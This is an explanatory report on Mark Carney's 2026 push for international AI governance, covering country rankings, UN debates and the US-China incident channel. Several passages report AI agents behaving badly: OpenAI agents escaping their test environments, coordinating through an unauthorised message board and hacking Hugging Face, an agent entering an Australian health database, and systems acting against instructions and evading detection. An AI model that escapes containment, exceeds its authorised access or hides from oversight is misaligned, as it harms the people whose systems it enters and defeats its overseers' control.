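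Rivalry between the United States and China is probably the greater obstacle. Both belong to the FSB, and by 2023 five Chinese banks were on the list. But banking is an easier subject for cooperation, because both countries lose if a large bank collapses and neither gains much militarily from understanding the other's capital rules. Frontier models help with cyberattacks and weapons research, and each government hopes to stay ahead. This could limit what a common body is allowed to do. Under the June order, Washington would not let Canadians or Germans use Fable 5, so it seems unlikely to let a board with Chinese members examine the model before release. The two governments might still agree on how to run a test, with each testing its own companies' models in private and reporting only the result, though other governments would have to trust that report.

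An international AI body would also need national regulators to carry out its standards, and without them it would have very little to review. When the G20 created the FSB, its members already had central banks and supervisors with the legal power to enter a bank, read its books and order changes. Few countries have anything comparable for AI. Canada has an AI Safety Institute, to which the June strategy gave $50 million, but that money is for research and does not give the institute the authority to stop the release of an AI system.

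The bank rules also took about ten years, while frontier labs replace their best models within months. That difference makes Solomon's insistence on speed in December understandable, but the FSB is not known for speed. Carney's two aims are also in tension, because the diversification he advised in June would mean more companies and countries able to build powerful models, and a technology stability body would have to bring them all in.

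### Hassabis's alternative

Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, had published a different plan on 14 July. He believes that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at almost all mental work, is "probably only a few short years away". According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, he wanted the United States to lead a new standards body, with money from the labs, that would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous.

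Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. The industry funds it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. FINRA can inspect, fine or expel a broker, whereas the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the institution Carney named, can only try to persuade governments. Solomon described a board that evaluates models before release, which is closer to Hassabis's plan than to the FSB.

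Hassabis's design avoids some of the problems of an FSB for AI. Several of the strongest labs are American, so one government could give the body real powers without waiting for two dozen others, and the labs could contribute engineers who understand the models. His proposal had also progressed faster. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea by 15 September.

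But labs that pay for their own oversight may expect it to be lenient, and FINRA works partly because American law makes most brokers join. Chinese labs would have little reason to submit to an American body. Canada might get safer models as a result, but it would have no vote on the standards and no protection from another order like the one in June.

The two designs could also work together. Finance needs both kinds of body, so the United States has FINRA to inspect firms and a seat at the FSB, where governments agree on what inspectors should look for. Carney's comparison is with the FSB, and he has not said who would inspect AI companies.

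## Are the United States, China, France and Canada the leaders in AI?

The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI. France and Canada belong to a group of perhaps eight countries whose ranking depends on the measure used, so they are not clearly third and fourth. The United Kingdom, which Carney left out, does at least as well as both on every measure in the table below that covers all three.

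Estado de Minas reported Carney's phrase as "at the forefront of AI", which is a looser claim than saying the four countries hold the top four places. A country could be at the forefront of safety research, for instance, without building the strongest models. But Carney named four countries, and most listeners would take that as a rough ranking.

Most of the figures in the table come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The shares of computing capacity, or compute, come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and chips. The last column is The Economist's count of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as reprinted in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. A dash means there is no separate figure for that country.

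| Country | Notable models, 2025 | Share of AI compute since 2022 | Private AI investment, 2025 ($bn) | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Rank at NeurIPS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 72% | 285.9 | 220,520 | 2 |
| China | 30 | about 10% | 12.4 | — | 1 |
| France | 1 | — | 4.4 | 18,820 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | — | 4.3 | 31,450 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | — | 5.9 | 34,370 | 4 |
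| Germany | — | — | 3.9 | 48,520 | 5 |
| South Korea | 5 | — | 1.8 | 5,960 | 3 |
| Israel | — | — | 3.6 | 5,190 | outside top 10 |
| Japan | — | — | 1.1 | 6,280 | outside top 10 |
| United Arab Emirates | — | — | — | 3,090 | outside top 10 |

### Models

In March 2026 the best American model, from Anthropic, was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). That figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, and a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026).

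The 39-point difference is a better measure of the gap than the percentage, because ratings of this kind have no natural zero. Under the standard formula for such ratings, the stronger model should win 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) of the votes, or about 56%, so people preferred Anthropic's answers only slightly. These votes were on ordinary answers, so they are a weak guide to how well a model can break into a computer network.

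France has a reasonable claim to third place in AI. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025) put the United States and China in front on performance tests and called France's Mistral "a competitive alternative". The case is weaker for Canada, whose main developer, Cohere, has concentrated on business software.

Counting notable models gives a different order. Epoch AI keeps a database of these models, which its staff select by hand for advancing the state of the art, mattering historically or drawing many citations. Stanford HAI charted the models from 2025 using the database as it stood on 12 February 2026. Among the places in the chart, South Korea came third with five models, a sixth of China's total, and four of the five came from LG's research division. Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong tied for fourth with one each. With numbers this small, a single release or a different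 judgement by Epoch AI's staff could change the order.

### Compute

Epoch AI's compute estimate, dated 27 October 2026, relies on customs records and includes the chips China makes for itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. China's share is probably the least certain, because smuggled chips are hard to trace. In April, Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 equaled roughly a third of the country's compute.

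No country clearly ranks third or fourth in AI. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that all of Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute.

France's position should improve. The same forecast puts its share of Europe's capacity at 37% by 2031, followed by Norway and Germany at 9% each. Epoch AI's list includes a one-gigawatt French campus planned for 2028, with close to 500,000 chips and Mistral as a user. But the United Arab Emirates is planning a campus five times as large with American companies, so France might not be third in the world even with a much bigger industry.

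American companies also own much of the compute outside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Training is even more concentrated. Dror Poleg calculated national shares of the estimated compute used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database as of August 2026, and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

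### Investment

Private investment in AI is the measure that comes closest to supporting Carney. His four countries were all in the top five in 2025, when the United States ranked first, followed by China, the United Kingdom, France and Canada. Stanford HAI's figures count venture capital and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million.

The United States attracted 23 times as much AI investment as China, which attracted more than twice as much as the United Kingdom, in third place. These figures leave out Chinese government-backed funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

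France was about $80 million ahead of Canada, and India was less than $200 million behind Canada, so one large deal could change the order of the three. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in March 2025, about nine times France's total for the year. Over 2013 to 2025, Canada ranks fourth with $19.6 billion and France falls to seventh with $15.6 billion, behind Israel and Germany.

### Researchers

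Stanford HAI's count of AI authors and inventors covers people with visible work such as papers, datasets and new models, but leaves out China. The United States leads, followed by India, Germany and the United Kingdom, with Canada fifth and France sixth. If China were included, Canada would probably be sixth.

Canada looks better for its size, with about 76 of these people for every 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States, 50 in the United Kingdom and 27 in France. Around 2020 far more of them were moving to Canada than leaving, but by 2025 more were leaving than arriving. In France, arrivals and departures were nearly equal by then.

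The Economist assigned each NeurIPS paper to the country where its first author works. In 2025 China came first, followed by the United States, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In 2016 all four of Carney's countries were in the top five, which were the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and Canada. France has since fallen to ninth and Canada to seventh as Asian research has grown.

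The pattern is similar among the most-cited papers. American authors contributed to 46 of the top 100 AI publications of 2024 and Chinese authors to 41, with Hong Kong and Australia next. Stanford HAI's chart of these publications lists ten places, including Canada but not France.

### What France and Canada bring

Both countries have something that most of their rivals lack, which is a well-known company of their own that builds general-purpose language models.

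Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind and the other two at Meta. The company became known for small open-weight models, beginning with Mistral 7B, which has about seven billion parameters and runs on modest hardware. It later built much larger ones, including Mistral Large 3, whose weights it released in December 2025. It sells models and services to companies and governments. A customer who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever a foreign government decides. Carney wanted this kind of secure access after the Anthropic order in June.

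Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, co-founded the Toronto company Cohere in 2019. Cohere sells mainly to businesses and governments, and it can install its models on a customer's own servers, which keeps sensitive data there. It has not tried to match the largest American labs in size. In August 2025, private investors including the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, as well as Canadian funds, valued it at $6.8 billion.

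Mistral was worth more than Cohere, at €11.7 billion, after the Dutch company ASML led its funding round in September 2025. Both companies give their governments an alternative to American suppliers, but they have far less money than the leading frontier labs. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025.

Canada's best claim to leadership is its research. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition system that led much of the field to adopt neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting connections between simple units. Hinton later helped found the Vector Institute in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio founded Mila in Montréal, which is one of the world's largest academic centres for neural network research. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with the French researcher Yann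 LeCun.

Bengio has since become one of the most prominent advocates of AI safety, and he took that case to the United Nations in September. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that about 30 governments support. LawZero, his non-profit in Montréal, is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and would have no goals of its own. Developers could use it to check AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high. The idea is still unproven at the level of frontier models, but the money that Canada and Germany promised LawZero in September gives Bengio a way to test it.

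Paris has public research institutions, such as the national computing institute Inria and the École normale supérieure, and a Meta laboratory that opened in 2015. LeCun, who started that laboratory, left Meta at the end of 2025 and headquartered his new company, AMI Labs, in Paris. This concentration of researchers helps explain how Mistral's founders could build a competitive model within months.

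### The case for the United Kingdom

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind there in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and it now develops Google's Gemini models. No company in France or Canada has a comparable record.

The count of notable models does not show much of this. A model counts for a country if at least one author of its launch paper belongs to an institution based there. Google, including DeepMind, had 12 notable models in 2025, but the United Kingdom had only one. The database must therefore have credited nearly all of Google's models to the United States alone, though some of the work on them surely happened in London.

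The British government also has more experience than Ottawa or Paris of examining frontier models. In 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and hired researchers from universities and frontier labs to test models for dangerous abilities. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Solomon wants an international board to do this kind of third-party evaluation. Britain also awarded about $1.6 billion in public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, five times as much as France, according to Stanford HAI.

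The best argument for leaving out the United Kingdom is that DeepMind belongs to an American company, while Mistral is based in France and Cohere in Canada. Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Has 602 Data Centres*, found that no British company owned any of the 100 most popular consumer AI products, though that ranking leaves out laboratories, business software and chip design. Foreign ownership also doesn't explain the absence of South Korea, whose notable models came largely from LG, a South Korean company.

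Carney was also standing next to his host, Macron, and was very unlikely to praise Britain's AI industry over France's. Li Ruiju, the Chinese academic Sputnik interviewed, gave much the same explanation.

### Does it matter who is third?

If the purpose of cooperation is to bind the companies that build frontier models, the United States and China matter much more than France and Canada. In June the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models with a single order. China requires companies to register generative AI services with its internet regulator before they offer them to the public. France and Canada have no such power over OpenAI or Alibaba. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), published three days after Carney spoke, the United States and China control most AI infrastructure. Rules agreed by those two countries would cover almost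 every frontier model.

Adding France and Canada would bring in Mistral, Cohere and some smaller developers. That could still be worthwhile because methods spread. A company a year behind may eventually build a model with the abilities that worried governments the year before, and may release its weights. Rules for only the leading labs might therefore delay the danger without removing it.

A government does not necessarily control the companies in its country, though. In *AI supply chain country report* (2026), Liu and Turobov distinguish where companies have their headquarters from where the work happens, and argue that neither is enough to give a government control. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. DeepMind is the opposite case. The British government can pass laws that apply to its offices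 and staff in Britain, but the US government can put pressure on its American parent company.

Other governments have power over AI without hosting a frontier lab. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and two of the three main suppliers of the fast memory those chips need are South Korean. A ranking of countries by their ability to slow AI development would put Taiwan and South Korea well above France and Canada. France has some influence through the European Union, whose AI law applies to foreign companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe and allows fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But that power belongs to the EU as a whole, so it is a better reason to invite the European Commission than to invite France alone.

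France and Canada have a stronger case for joining the talks if expertise and trust count. The United States and China are each likely to suspect that the other's safety proposals are meant to slow it down. Countries with good researchers but less chance of leading in AI could suggest tests, examine the results and host the talks. Canada has Bengio and LawZero, and both countries have people who can build large models and understand the technical arguments. But both are American allies, so Beijing may not regard them as neutral intermediaries.

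Britain persuaded the United States and China to sign the same declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and France and Canada signed it too. When France hosted a later summit in the same series, in Paris in February 2025, China and Canada signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. This suggests that Britain was better placed than France to get the United States and China to agree, although Trump's return to office between the two summits had made that much harder.

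## How did Washington and Beijing respond in September?

Neither government appears to have answered Carney. No known statement from the White House, the State Department or China's foreign ministry mentions what he said about AI on 20 September. But both governments set out their views on global AI rules over the following week, when leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly and Trump was preparing to host Xi in Washington. The Trump administration rejected international control of AI, while China supported global governance with the UN as its main forum. The two then agreed on their own channel for handling AI incidents, without Canada or France.

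### No direct reply

Carney had given them little to answer, with no terms and no date for a meeting, so a spokesperson could easily ignore the remark.

On Monday 21 September, China's foreign ministry held its first briefing after Carney's remarks. The first question was about Xi's state visit to the United States, which Beijing had just announced (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026*, 2026). On Tuesday, spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about AI governance and whether Trump and Xi might discuss it. He replied that China had repeatedly stated its position and that all parties should work together on open and inclusive AI, according to China Daily's *China calls for open, inclusive AI development for good* (2026).

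The question was about the United States and China, and the answer used standard wording, though it sounds a little like Carney. In June, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had advocated "openness and inclusiveness" in much the same terms, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026).

Trump attacked global control of AI at the General Assembly on Tuesday, two days after Carney spoke. His administration had held this view for at least a year, so he would probably have said the same if Carney had not spoken. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to The National Interest's *Kratsios On AI*.

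### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Carney also signed a written appeal that week, which is much more precise than his remarks on the islands. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on Monday 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text and the first signatories.

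This is the joint statement that The Canadian Press described without a title and dated to Tuesday 22 September. The passages the agency quoted match the Finnish text word for word, and the number of countries, 20, is the same in both. The agency's date is a day late, because Stubb's office published the document on Monday afternoon, and AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) also dates it to Monday. Later documents cite this text as the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

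The signatories want AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control, and they make separate requests of three groups:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and third-party evaluation. The evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
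- **UN member states** should build on existing international mechanisms and explore the new institution that Carney endorsed in September.

AFP reported that the leaders had urged "binding safety measures", which is stronger than the text. The leaders ask companies to include mandatory testing in their own protocols, but they don't promise to pass laws requiring it. A company could comply by adopting an internal rule and later change it. The request for shared incident reports, which tell authorities or other developers when an AI system causes harm or nearly does, requires more of governments. A government can't pass on reports that its companies never file, so incident reporting needs some national rule or agreement.

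The first list has 22 names. Two are Finnish, because the president and the prime minister both signed, and one is Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries:

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain, Turkey |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore |
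| Middle East | Bahrain, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America | Canada |

Stubb's office gave the same total, 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). On Tuesday, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Another country may have joined by then, since the Call remained open to other leaders, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice.

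The first list of signatories does not include France, the United States or China, the three countries Carney had named alongside Canada the day before. The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea are also missing, and Canada and Germany are the only G7 members on it. The signatories could offer the Call broad support from several continents, but few of them have companies that build frontier models.

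It is unclear whether Stubb and Støre had invited the three governments. France had plans of its own, including the Security Council meeting it was about to hold and the declaration it would sign with Canada in November. Macron did not sound opposed to the content. In his speech to the General Assembly on Tuesday, he called for the capacity to audit AI models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But he also said that a global race to build frontier models was under way and that France meant to join it. Because France hopes to catch up, it has some reason to hesitate over new obligations for the leading companies.

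Governments usually need more than a day to agree on a text with 22 signatories, so Carney's office had probably seen the Call before he flew to Saint-Pierre. If so, when he appealed to the two superpowers on Sunday, he knew he would be signing a statement with mostly middle powers on Monday. The two efforts fit together reasonably well, because middle powers could show that many countries wanted rules but couldn't impose them on the leading labs without Washington and Beijing.

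### Trump at the General Assembly

National delegations raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the general debate in New York, compared with five four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a risk management framework shared by many countries, with independent oversight. He urged the leading AI countries to improve dialogue and transparency with one another. Carney's appeal was similar, but Guterres wanted those countries to work within a wider UN effort.

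Xinhua reported that Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that the United States "totally rejects". He called the technology "super intelligence" and promised, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." But he also said that the United States would watch AI closely and try to keep its lead safely and responsibly.

*Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune report, noted the awkward timing of Trump's remarks. The heads of two of America's leading AI companies were on their way to the UN to ask for the kind of oversight he had just denounced.

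### The Security Council meeting

France held the Security Council presidency in September, which let it choose subjects for discussion. It convened a ministerial meeting on frontier AI on 23 September, chaired by its foreign minister. The Council had discussed AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation calls this the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

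The Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI safety belonged there. It argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Much of this knowledge also has peaceful uses, which makes it hard to restrict.

Recent incidents gave the meeting some urgency. In July, autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A UN scientific panel described the episode when the General Assembly opened. On the day of the Council meeting, Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister and one of the Call's first signatories, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health statistics database.

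Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, was among the speakers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke as well. Their requests, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), overlapped a good deal:

| Speaker | Incidents | Testing and standards | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
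| Bengio | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | — | International agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying them | Common standards for measuring abilities and assessing risks | Secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities and threats |
| Amodei | A notification system for those that matter to global security | Common tests for misuse and loss of control, with ways to verify commitments | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
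| Delangue | Compulsory sharing of full records of what AI agents did | Stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosure | Wider use of open-source AI tools |

Bengio grouped the dangers under catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. "The dangers are real and imminent," he told the Council, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He said that some systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, and that no country could contain such risks alone.

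Altman wanted companies to build a system only if they had strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He said labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. AFP's *At UN, OpenAI's Altman calls 'for extreme care' in AI* (2026) reports that he also warned the industry against accepting too much risk just because the benefits seemed too important to delay. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so the company had failed to meet part of the standard he described.

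Amodei's requests were the most practical for rival governments because he began with something they might all accept. A treaty has banned biological weapons since the 1970s, and a ban on using AI to make them would mostly extend that rule. But the treaty has no inspection system, and a ban on AI misuse would have the same weakness unless governments could check what models can do. His second request, for evaluation and verification, would help with this, but it is much harder to meet because a state would have to let others learn something about its best models.

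Delangue worried most about unequal access to AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and everyone else. He thought that science-fiction imagery and fear-based stories about AI should not guide policy, and that open-source tools would spread both capability and control. Hugging Face depends on people sharing models openly, so he had a commercial interest in promoting them. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, which is the kind of problem Bengio worried about. But Delangue's request for full records of agents' actions came from direct experience of an attack. Investigators need to know what each agent did and in what order, and the company that built the agents usually has the best records.

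Most of what the four wanted could begin with agreed definitions, compatible tests and a way to send warnings, with national governments enforcing the rules. None of them asked for a world regulator that could approve or forbid models. The most plausible reading of Carney's remarks is that he was calling for the same limited cooperation.

Speaking for the United States, Kratsios still objected, saying that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also told the Council that rapid progress in AI was no reason to impose international controls, according to *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT.

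The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned major powers against using their strength in AI to pursue "digital hegemony". He wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight. Liberia's ambassador argued that the Council had to prepare a common defence before a collapse, but warned against both overregulation and underregulation.

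The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind all UN members, but the United States, China, France, Britain and Russia can each veto them. With Washington firmly opposed, the Council could discuss AI rules but was very unlikely to impose any. Canada had no seat on the Council in 2026. The other three countries Carney had named met there three days after his appeal, and two of them disagreed about whether global governance of AI was desirable.

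### Why Washington objects

The American position is partly about sovereignty, because Trump does not want an international body to decide what American companies may build. Most leading labs are American, so any global limit on frontier models would mainly restrict them, and other governments could vote for limits that barely affect their own companies.

The Trump administration refused to share its power over AI, but it used that power when it saw a security reason. Its June order against Anthropic was a drastic intervention in the market. Reuters described the split between Washington and Beijing as partly about whether to leave AI "largely to market forces", which is too simple as a description of American policy.

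Competition with China is another reason. Trump told the General Assembly that he wanted to keep American leadership, and the National Interest commentary on Kratsios's 2025 speech listed lasting leadership among the speech's main messages. If American labs obeyed strict international rules while Chinese labs quietly ignored them, the United States could lose its advantage. International inspectors might also learn secrets that would help a competitor. These concerns are reasonable, because nobody has yet shown how to verify limits on AI without revealing a lot about the models.

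The administration also distrusts the international bodies that would carry out such cooperation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that many international efforts favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan named the UN, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies producing AI frameworks. But it supported cooperation among like-minded countries.

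The Australian case shows the weakness of relying only on national control. An American company's agent got into an Australian government system, and Australia could not have prevented this by supervising its own AI labs. If Washington wants sole authority over American labs, other countries will want some assurance that it will use that authority to protect them too. Trump offered to watch the technology closely but did not offer foreign governments a role in overseeing it.

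### Why Beijing prefers the UN

China's position was more favourable to global rules. On 15 September, five days before Carney spoke, Guo said no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He called for a global framework based on broad agreement and for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The day before Guo's remarks, Chinese authorities had released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks and recommendations for managing them.

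Beijing did not support the American executives' calls for a slowdown. On 14 September a reporter asked Guo about appeals from Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk for companies to slow work on frontier technology. Guo answered that spreading threat narratives about AI served nobody's interests, according to Xinhua's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026). A slowdown could suit China if it let Chinese labs catch up, but it could also preserve the American lead or give Washington another argument for restricting exports. Guo's remarks on the two days are compatible, since a government can want safeguards without wanting a pause.

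Fu gave the fullest account of the Chinese position at the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. He criticised exclusive "small circles" and attempts to make countries choose sides. He said such groups slow technical progress, harm smaller countries' development and split technical standards, which makes systems incompatible and creates new security risks.

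Chinese officials often use "small circles" to mean American-led groups that exclude China, and the US-led pact on AI supply chains is an obvious example. The complaint is self-interested, because American export controls have cut off China's access to advanced chips. But Fu's point about standards is sound. If the United States and China define and test for dangerous models differently, each will find it hard to trust the other's results, and developers in third countries may have to meet both sets of standards.

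Beijing also has reasons to like the UN, where developing countries form a large majority and many have close ties to China. Fu wanted them to have more representation and a stronger voice in AI governance, and he said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Xi had promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 8, 2026* (2026). Governments that receive training may later support China's ideas about standards, although they may also simply need the training.

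Fu said that the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative, had been set up in Shanghai, and he invited more countries to join. He called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Canada and France might dispute that, because in 2020 they led the launch of the Global Partnership on AI, a looser group of governments that did not include China. Beijing is open to global governance but prefers institutions where it has influence, much as Canada and France once preferred to start with friendly governments.

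*Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) describes Beijing as "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN. Beijing's September statements go little further than that. Fu spoke of regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, but in Xinhua's account he did not offer to let foreign evaluators test Chinese models. The Call asks for evaluators with sufficient access, which Beijing may find harder to agree to than general support for global governance.

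### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi met in Washington later in the week for a three-day summit. On Friday 25 September the White House said the two countries would establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on Saturday and said the governments would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with a dialogue planned for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, described the Chinese statement as a single page with few details.

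Such a channel could be useful even if the two governments did not trust each other. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese network, Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack by the American government, and a quick warning could stop them from retaliating. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which has a similar purpose. But they did not say what would count as an AI incident or how quickly each side would have to report one.

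They also did not quite agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Researchers normally reserve "super intelligence" for AI far more capable than people. China's foreign ministry said only that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, without promising to adopt the term, according to Zhao (2026) in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*. The difference matters a little because officials will need shared definitions to report incidents to each other.

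Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, which is almost the same wording as the Call, though he had not signed it. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. They still reached an agreement, probably because both could see the value of a warning system without accepting the other's view of AI.

### How far the two positions fit Carney's appeal

Washington's position left room for only the weakest form of Carney's idea. The United States was willing to deal directly with China on a narrow problem, so it could in principle do the same with France and Canada. A common set of tests that each country applied to its own companies would also leave American regulators in charge. But Carney asked for proper regulation, and Trump had promised to encourage AI, not rein it in. A technology stability body with any say over American models would almost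 certainly count as a "globalist scheme". The United States was also unlikely to make an exception for Canada, because the two countries were in a trade war.

China is closer to Carney on regulation than on who should decide. Guo wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", which is close to "safe and effective". But Chinese officials would probably resist a permanent group of four, at least in public. Mao Ning had said in June that major countries should not own AI, and a group of two superpowers and two rich American allies would be hard to defend to the developing countries whose support Beijing wants.

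Beijing seems to accept small groups if they supplement the UN and include China. China belongs to the Financial Stability Board, which is outside the UN and much smaller. It had also just made an AI agreement with the United States alone when a reporter asked Guo, on Monday 28 September, whether the American dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He restated China's support for the UN as the main channel but also called talks with Washington "an important pathway", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

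All these efforts overlapped most on incident reporting. The Call's signatories wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, all four speakers at the Security Council asked for some version of this, and Trump and Xi agreed to a channel for it. Carney had not mentioned it on Saint-Pierre. Sharing reports would be a modest start compared with common regulation, and the channel that Washington and Beijing created gave Canada and France no right to the information shared through it.

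## What came of Carney's talks in China in November?

According to the Canadian government, Carney and Xi agreed in China on 17 November to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance, but they named no body to do it and set no date. The next day Carney called the absence of global governance "an enormous risk" and suggested that governments begin by monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. Trump again opposed global rules, but he also discussed AI with Xi. His Treasury secretary said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

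The leaders of Canada, China and the United States were all in Shenzhen, in southern China, for the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. France, the fourth country Carney had named in September, is not a member.

### The meeting with Xi

Carney and Xi met on the morning of Tuesday 17 November, the day before the summit opened. Much of their public discussion was about trade. In January they had launched a "strategic partnership", under which Canada cut its 100% tariff on Chinese electric vehicles to 6.1% for up to 49,000 vehicles a year, and China lowered its tariffs on canola and other Canadian farm products (Castillo 2026, *Xi and Carney call for deeper ties*, Associated Press). The day before the meeting, Carney said that Canada could turn to Chinese carmakers if talks with Trump failed to preserve an integrated North American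 car industry.

In Shenzhen, the two leaders extended and expanded the January arrangement. China will reduce tariffs on about $400 million more in Canadian exports, including $116 million of frozen pork and $285 million of fish and seafood, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney advances Canada’s strategic partnership with China* (2026). In exchange, Canada will waive import duties on certain Chinese steel and aluminium products for two more years and add another 32 categories.

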